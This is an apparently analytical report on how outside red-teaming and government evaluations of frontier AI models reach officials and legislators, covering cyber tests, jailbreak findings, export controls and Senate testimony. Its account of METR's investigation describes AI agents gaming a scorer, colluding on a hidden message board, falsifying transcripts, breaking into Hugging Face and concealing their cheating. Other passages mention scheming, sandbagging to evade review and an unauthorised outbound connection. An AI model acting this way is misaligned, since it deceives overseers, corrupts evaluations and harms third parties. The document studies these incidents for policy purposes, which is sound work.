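
A government tester's finding reaches step 2 of the five-step scale almost as soon as the tester writes it down, because officials can read it without waiting for publication. They can also act on details too sensitive to publish, such as an unfixed flaw in banking software. But if they do nothing, the public may never learn about the finding.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. Neither is a regulator, and both need developers' consent to test a model before its release. The EU's AI Office, covered in a later section, has a legal power to evaluate models.

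### How a model reaches a government tester

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

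The developer then gives the institute access to the model, usually shortly before launch. The institute tests the model and sends the developer the results privately, so that the company can try to fix any problems. The institute can also brief ministers and the security agencies. If the results are published at all, this happens last, usually as a summary from the institute or in the developer's system card. The two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model at the end of 2024, but a government can also withhold results, as it did with the report on the NIST-linked exercise in Arlington.

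In February 2025, the US institute agreed to design tests jointly with Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data. Scale would run the tests for developers of any size, and each developer could choose whether to share its results with the institute, so the government might not see them either. Scale said that the institute would use the evaluation data to inform standards and policies, and that the government would avoid the cost of building its own testing operation. The arrangement could bring in small developers that the institute had no time to test. But developers with alarming results could keep them private, just as companies could withdraw unnoticed from METR's four-company report.

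### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, warned that the model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. Such a warning also advertises the product, so governments had good reason to want an independent check. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the British institute's task was to find out whether Mythos was a real step change in hacking ability and where the risk lay, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had early access and had tested models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems.

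The AI Security Institute started with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos network access and told it to attack. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

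Mythos failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes operational technology (systems that control industrial equipment). The institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections.

Any reassurance from this failure was short-lived. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions had been equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still have come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. Its success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence of progress.

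The AI Security Institute concluded from its April tests that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off an alarm. The tests may also have understated Mythos's ability. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker with more money could let it run for longer.

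The trend may matter more to officials than any single result. In November 2025, the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though the institute couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. During a year-long public consultation, capabilities would almost triple at the November rate and grow almost sixfold at the February rate.

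By September the institute was also testing whether a model would attack targets it hadn't been asked to attack. In its simulations with GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, such attacks became rare once the testers stated the limits more explicitly. Officials could respond with a practical, inexpensive rule requiring anyone who gives an AI agent network access to spell out what it may not touch. The rule would need support from tests in more realistic conditions, since signs that the targets weren't real may have influenced Astra's behavior.

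Models can learn a lot about who is testing them, and a model that knows a government is watching may behave differently elsewhere. In April, the AI Security Institute described putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the agent's human operators, and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

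### Advice to British organisations

The institute published its advice in the same post as the April results. It wrote that Mythos could exploit poorly secured systems and that more models like it were likely to follow, so organisations should install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, and keep thorough logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The two bodies also published a joint post on how defenders could use advanced AI.

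This reaches step 3 because a government body cited the findings in its own advice, as Singapore's IMDA did. A hospital that updates its software on that advice is safer even if Parliament never debates the subject. But security specialists had recommended regular updates and access controls for decades before Mythos, and the institute itself calls them basics. The tests did more to give organisations a new reason to act quickly than to change what the government wanted them to do.

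### CAISI and the DeepSeek evaluation

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks, including those from foreign AI systems. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

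In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company to test them. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Lutnick cited the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted.

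The findings reached step 3 at once, when a member of the cabinet used them in a policy argument. They are much less likely to have changed his mind. The administration's AI action plan had already called for American dominance in AI and for evaluations of Chinese models, so the results supported existing policy. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it suggests that a government will more readily publicise a test that embarrasses a foreign rival than one that embarrasses a domestic company whose cooperation the testers need.

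### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, the administration's work on AI security had accelerated in April after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Because the warning came from the developer, this is at best indirect evidence that outside testers influenced policy. The British results may have made the warning more credible in Washington, but nobody has documented that they did.

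*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design the framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects secret networks, decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

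Thirty days would be generous compared with the three days that Apollo Research had with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. But the order sets no consequences if the government finds something alarming. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody has to publish the results. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in designing the framework, although Davis Wright Tremaine expects the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

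Earlier drafts were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft that Trump walked away from in May had a 90-day review period, and that an early, unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans in the spring, so the companies had a chance to object and may well have done so. But the changes also fit Trump's dislike of regulation, and there is no public record of which company asked for what.

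The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the order could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets, and gathering sensitive details of many models in government systems would create a target for hackers. Companies that took part might face closer questioning about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

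Such questions could give commissioned testers considerably more influence. A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI can't take her report to the NSA, but the NSA could ask OpenAI for it. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the riskiest models to hand over such results, but under Trump's order a company can refuse.

### The jailbreak that took two models offline

Later in June, the government intervened far more forcefully than the executive order provided for. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Within days, Amazon researchers got around those safeguards and could use Fable 5 to look for software flaws and produce working attacks. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the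 United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

The restrictions lasted about three weeks, though the government let trusted American organisations resume using Mythos 5 earlier. Anthropic blocked the workaround in most cases by improving its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and stop dangerous requests. The company admitted that the new version would also stop some harmless requests. It promised the government wider early access to models that could affect national security, along with information about jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the president had said less than a month earlier that approval was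 not required.

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but its researchers didn't work for Anthropic, so their testing was external red teaming. An official decision (step 4) followed, and the evidence that the testing caused it is unusually good. ITPro attributes the controls to Amazon's discovery, and the Commerce Department gave the possibility of circumventing the safeguards as its reason. Anthropic got its model back after largely closing that route around the safeguards.

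Confirming step 5 would still require the department's internal papers, because officials may have had another motive. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label. After the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in early access could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials who wanted to put pressure on Anthropic could have used Amazon's discovery to do so.

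Anthropic also disputed how serious the finding was. It said that most of its models could find the same vulnerability and demonstrate the same attack, and that Amazon's work hadn't used any ability unique to Mythos. If that is right, the government withdrew two models over something people could still do with other models. Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks only afterwards. The case shows that an outside finding can be very influential, but officials had no agreed way to decide how much weight to give this one.

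### A framework that only some developers have read

Anthropic and OpenAI complained that the government's safety reviews were inconsistent, and hoped that the new framework would make them more predictable. Partly in response to such complaints, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The regulator would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. The Straits Times reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had made a similar proposal. This is a clear case of developers, rather than external red teamers, influencing policy.

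CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, but did not describe its contents. At a meeting the next day, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry worry other developers may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

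Keeping the benchmark itself classified makes sense because its questions could help a criminal, and a developer who knew them could train a model to underperform and escape review. Those reasons apply much less to the rules about who shares what with whom, and when. In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its briefings. An early look matters most for their models, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

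The secrecy also affects independent red teamers. Someone who discovers that a model can break into a certain kind of system can't find out whether that would put the model over the NSA's threshold, or what evidence would persuade officials that it does. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than two months after the first briefing. The unknowns that Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

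### Extensive testing but no frontier bill in Britain

Alarming test results may not lead officials to make stronger rules. Britain's institute has tested advanced models since 2023 and has published some of the most detailed results of any government. But the UK government's September 2026 update on its AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI, the most advanced models, even though ministers had already had five months to consider a model that could take over a simulated company network on its own.

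Five months is a short time to prepare a statute, and ministers may reasonably have decided to respond to the findings by improving defences first. It is easier for a British hospital to install software updates than for Parliament to control a model built in California. Ministers may also hesitate to threaten American companies with strict rules because those companies let the institute test their unreleased models and could withdraw that access. This last explanation is a guess based on the incentives, and no official is known to have given it.

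The American decision on Fable 5 was faster. Amazon's researchers found one disputed workaround, and two models went offline within days. The British institute had run repeated trials, compared several models and explained the limits of its results, but the British government's main public response was advice. The Commerce Department had export controls it could use immediately and was willing to use them. Britain's institute can't suspend a model, however worrying its results. The quality of the evidence seems to have mattered less than whether someone with legal power wanted to act, although a comparison of two governments can't establish a general rule.

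It is also possible that Britain would have done even less without its institute. Ministers would have relied on Anthropic's description of Mythos, and the National Cyber Security Centre would have had less reason to treat the danger as urgent. That benefit depends on continued access to American models. If the unpublished US framework does prevent developers from sharing them with foreign governments before release, British officials will have to wait for the launch.

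## Testimony and investigations: findings before legislators

A member of Congress who wants to know how an AI model behaves usually has to ask the developer, a former employee, or an outsider who has tested it. Government institutes report to ministers and departments, so legislators depend more on witnesses, letters and published reports. In 2023, outside experts' findings about biological weapons reached both the Senate and the White House. In 2026, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

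### Biological weapons in 2023

In early 2023, Anthropic worked with biosecurity specialists to test whether its Claude models could help someone make a biological weapon. One was Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector and co-founder of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic's account, *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023), describes more than 150 hours with such experts over six months. They found that the models could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were rare in most of the areas they studied, but not all, and larger models were more capable.

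Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the results to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before the company published that account. He testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that models could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, and he asked for a system of testing and auditing for powerful new models.

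By then the findings had already reached the executive branch. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had briefed government officials, who found the results disquieting. Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande briefing officials at the White House in spring 2023. A chatbot had given him a recipe, and he brought test tubes of the ingredients, which could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly.

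President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. Its duty to share red-team results covered tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The duty applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a thousandth of the computing power threshold for other models. The order also called for screening of synthetic DNA purchases in federally funded research.

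Anthropic's account, the testimony and the order are public, so there is little doubt that the tests took place, that senators heard the results, and that the order addressed the same danger three months later. The evidence for the briefings is Amodei's own account and Bloomberg's reporting. The claim that the briefings shaped the order is only an inference, because no known public draft or memo shows what officials would have written without them.

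On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, Anthropic and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models for risks including biological ones. His testimony therefore can't have prompted the promise, though the spring briefings might have. Officials also had other sources. In June, Soice and colleagues had reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) that students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. An official alarmed by that exercise would still have been responding to external red teaming, though not Anthropic's.

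Among the biological provisions, the duty to report test results on weapons fits Anthropic's findings well, but tests of a chatbot give little reason for the special threshold for models trained on genetic sequences. Biosecurity specialists had also wanted DNA screening for years, and the US health department had issued voluntary guidance on it in 2010.

The findings therefore reached step 3 of the five-step scale, since Amodei cited them in a policy debate. A matching rule followed, which meets step 4, but step 5 is missing. It also matters that Anthropic, the developer, wanted people to hear these findings. It commissioned the tests, briefed the officials and sent its chief executive to the Senate. If it had preferred to keep the results private, Casagrande would have been in much the same position as the pharmacist with her non-disclosure agreement.

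Legislators have also heard red teaming offered as reassurance. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records a September 2024 hearing of the same subcommittee, at which former employees of AI companies testified. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, recalled Sam Altman assuring him in his office that there would be "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails". Altman was referring to the practice of red teaming rather than to any red team's findings.

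### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR then investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

The investigators were reconstructing what agents had already done, so this was not red teaming in the strict sense of attacking a model to see what it would do. But METR and Redwood also attack OpenAI's monitoring systems, and their work on the incident raised the same problems of access and redaction. An ordinary red-team finding would probably have less influence, because this attack had a real victim.

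Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had put its datasets together, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used.

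METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. These credits made METR dependent on OpenAI for resources it needed to do the work.

OpenAI also set the scope, excluding earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and how it had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. These exclusions matter to a legislator, who may care more about OpenAI's conduct than its agents'. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

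OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data (the flag) as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the software couldn't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they noticed other agents' activity in a shared software repository, and one of them used the repository to set up a message board.

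About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, the scorer did no such check. The agents then organised large joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with their own records, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these. About 700 agents took part.

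Agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. This is useful to anyone writing rules because an auditor who relies on an agent's logs has to consider whether the agent altered them.

The investigators had far more material than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They admitted that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their substantive claims.

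METR had recently called for more thorough investigations than this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Two experts quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel companies to testify and hand over documents, and bring in groups such as METR to help.

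### The Senate hearing on 30 September

METR had advised the federal government in writing for years before it testified about the attack. METR's *Updates* lists responses to official consultations since June 2023, including suggestions in October 2024 on red teaming for a proposed reporting rule. Cotra was also due to address senators on 16 September 2026 at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders organised, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

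The public hearing took place two weeks later, before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley, who said that Altman had declined an invitation. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators in written evidence that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do. METR published the evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

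Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Painter presented METR's main findings to the senators. He described the Hugging Face attack as an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal" and said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. According to Liu, he said about 10,000 agents were launched, whereas METR's report gives tens of thousands. The figures for the message board and the attack match those in METR's report.

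Painter asked the government and developers to tell the public more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several lawmakers supported his call for public reporting of incidents. This support is good evidence for step 3, because METR had based the recommendation on its own investigation.

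Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, testified about work closer to red teaming. Apollo studies what it calls scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. Hobbhahn recommended better monitoring and independent evaluations throughout a model's development, and asked that humans remain able to inspect models' reasoning.

One of his exchanges shows how a technical finding can enter a legislative debate. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways humans couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people couldn't fully understand. Asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such a system, he said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

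In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), his post about the hearing, Hobbhahn cites evidence from Apollo's tests along with Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. An outside witness may have to use a developer's own numbers for what happens inside the company.

The senators mostly used the attack to support positions that don't depend on METR's details. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for damage their systems cause, as other manufacturers are. He didn't need METR to persuade him that AI companies should be accountable, since Blumenthal had told the 2024 hearing that the two of them already had a draft framework for that. Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord as unenforceable. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted Congress to act faster.

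Other senators disagreed about China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. METR's evidence couldn't settle that dispute, which was about Chinese politics.

The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law in response by mid-November. A court may act first, because the day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

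### What the dates rule out

The order of events shows which actions METR's report could have influenced.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 21 July | Senator Mark Warner proposes mandatory testing by the National Security Agency before release |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Late July | House members propose the AI Kill Switch Act and a bill requiring independent security audits |
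| 29 July | METR and Redwood start work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| Early September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a pause in advanced AI development |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quits the industry |
| 9 September | Hawley writes to OpenAI; OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on slowing down |
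| 30 September | Painter and Hobbhahn testify |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 5 November | METR publishes its reports on Anthropic |

METR's report can't have caused anything that legislators proposed in July. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the audit bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu, who proposed the Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague, presented it as a response to a model that had "gone rogue". The incident may have influenced when lawmakers made their proposals more than what they proposed, since six lawmakers from two parties are unlikely to have written an audit bill from scratch in a few days. Warner made his proposal before the disclosure, then cited the incident in support of it.

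Other legislators acted before METR published. At a hearing the week after the disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell asked a witness about the attack and the need for strong federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. On 31 July, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter published by the consumer group Public Citizen, called for a congressional investigation. Senate Democrats followed with their own letter on 3 August, which the Center for AI Safety describes as part of bipartisan pressure for a public framework on AI.

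Pressure from officials may also have helped prompt the investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and that state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. The institute writes that OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood "in response". This may mean that OpenAI was responding partly to these officials, or only to the incident and the outcry in general. In either case, officials were already asking questions before METR had any findings.

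Hawley's inquiry, which he opened two weeks after the report, is the most plausible example of METR's influence. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) quotes his letter to Altman, which cites "new, disturbing evidence" and complains that OpenAI had redacted many important details. He asked 16 detailed questions. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes another complaint, that OpenAI had disclosed little to its "partner auditors" and limited what they could investigate.

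Hawley seems to have read the outside investigation, or at least a summary of it, and used its limits as a reason to ask for more. But the evidence that disturbed him may have come from OpenAI's own report. He was particularly angry that the company had continued testing after it detected rogue behaviour, and METR had said little about what happened before 7 July. Even then, METR had some indirect influence, since OpenAI's report drew partly on its work. Opening an inquiry is an official decision, so it could count as step 4, though it is still far from making a rule.

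The letter also points to a rival cause, as Hawley mentioned in it that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The previous day, Coxon had quit the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* directly attributes that week's calls for new rules to Coxon's warnings, and notes that they came from lawmakers who don't often join debates about AI. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* also credits Coxon with setting off the alarm. Neither article credits METR's report with prompting these reactions.

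Coxon's resignation may have had such an effect because it came after the incidents. Earlier warnings from employees had drawn a narrower response, but by September a legislator could point to something that had gone wrong. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in AI safety, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. This is a judgement from someone who wants strong regulation, but the timing of events is consistent with his view.

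The attack also explains some actions taken after METR's report. Casar and Sanders cited the incident when they unveiled their bill to pause advanced AI. But the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that Casar had already called in July for legislation to slow AI down. On 4 September, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked developers to agree on a safety pact. They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in a statement included in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They may have had METR's findings in mind, but OpenAI's first disclosure would have given them enough reason to act.

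Developers were also lobbying. On 9 September, three weeks before Painter asked for more public reporting, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. If Congress requires companies to report incidents, both METR and OpenAI could claim some credit. Developers may want regulation for reasons evaluators don't share, such as preferring one national law to many state laws. California signed a law on independent AI auditors the same day, too soon after METR's report for the report to have prompted it.

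Public opinion gave legislators another reason to act. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Such polls can't show whether the attack, Coxon or worries about jobs had influenced voters, but they suggest that a senator who called for regulation in September was taking little electoral risk, regardless of what METR had found.

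METR probably contributed by making a shocking event easier to understand. Without its report, senators would have had only OpenAI's version of what the agents did and why, and no outside witness who had read the transcripts. METR's account matters for the quality of a future law, even if it did little to create demand for one.

### Little visible response to the November report

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before came out two days after the midterm elections. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a long reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, but no legislator or official. Mowshowitz had hoped that someone in Congress would demand the unredacted version, but there is no clear public sign that anyone has. Members may have asked privately, and Congress has other priorities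 between an election and a change of control.

Congress also had more immediate security worries that month. On 18 November, intelligence and homeland security officials appeared before a House committee after outages had grounded flights and disrupted banks. They included Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the White House's task force on superintelligence. Lonsdorf (2026) reports in *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* that the outages dominated the hearing and that the officials denied the outages were cyberattacks. Members also fiercely questioned the homeland security secretary about immigration enforcement.

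The same day, Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton that AI-enabled cyber threats were outpacing the country's defences. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) gives examples from their letter, including flaws that AI had found in the programming language PHP, disruption to banking and stolen Japanese data. Those examples do not include METR's report.

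But one of the senators' examples did come from outside testing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had reported that a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation while Cohere was testing it. That finding reached step 3 when the senators cited it. A single suspicious connection is easier to explain in a letter than METR's estimate, which has a wide margin of error, and the model's Chinese origin may also have helped.

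### A test ordered by a senator

The new Congress has not yet sat, so it has not formally proposed or passed any legislation. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and supporters of the July proposals will have to reintroduce them. As of mid-September, Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not published the text of the bill they were writing on catastrophic risks.

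The clearest plan so far comes from Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, who had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to test popular chatbots covertly. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that the four chatbots tested, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all kept to their safety restrictions at first. But within 12 hours, testers had obtained information from each that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, including possible targets, equipment and methods. Hassan called for legislation and plans to hold hearings in the new Congress.

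The GAO's test was external red teaming in the strict sense, and its results reached a legislator unusually directly, without a developer having to approve the report or a journalist having to notice it. Hassan had requested the test, so she was evidently already concerned and the results probably didn't change her mind, but they gave her evidence to put to less concerned colleagues. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that its safeguards had since improved considerably. Any developer can give the same reply if its models change faster than official reports are published.

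A strong law would still be hard to pass. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto from President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress, which is close to what Painter asked for, might attract such majorities. He is less hopeful about rules that would slow development.

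Congress can demand information without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests that committees ask company staff under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. A committee could also subpoena the reports of testers bound by non-disclosure agreements.

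## Laws that require outside testing, and where they send the results

A law can require a developer to hand over test results every time it releases a model, whereas a congressional subpoena produces documents once, after someone thinks to ask for them. Since 2023, governments have written red teaming or outside audits into many orders, statutes and voluntary codes, but many of these rules let the company keep the findings to itself, and few send them to an official who could restrict a model.

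### How red teaming got into the rules

While President Biden's 2023 executive order was still in force, IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, explained why red teaming appeals to regulators. A generative model's answers vary with small changes in the prompt, so numerical standards for them are hard to write. A government can instead list the outcomes it most wants to avoid and have independent testers look for them. Regulators of health care and driverless cars already use independent testing this way.

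The G7 called for independent external testing through methods such as red teaming, and Canada recommended adversarial testing in a voluntary code. Colorado's AI law let companies cite red teaming as evidence that they had complied. These policies adopt red teaming as a practice, but IAPP doesn't trace any of them to something a red team found.

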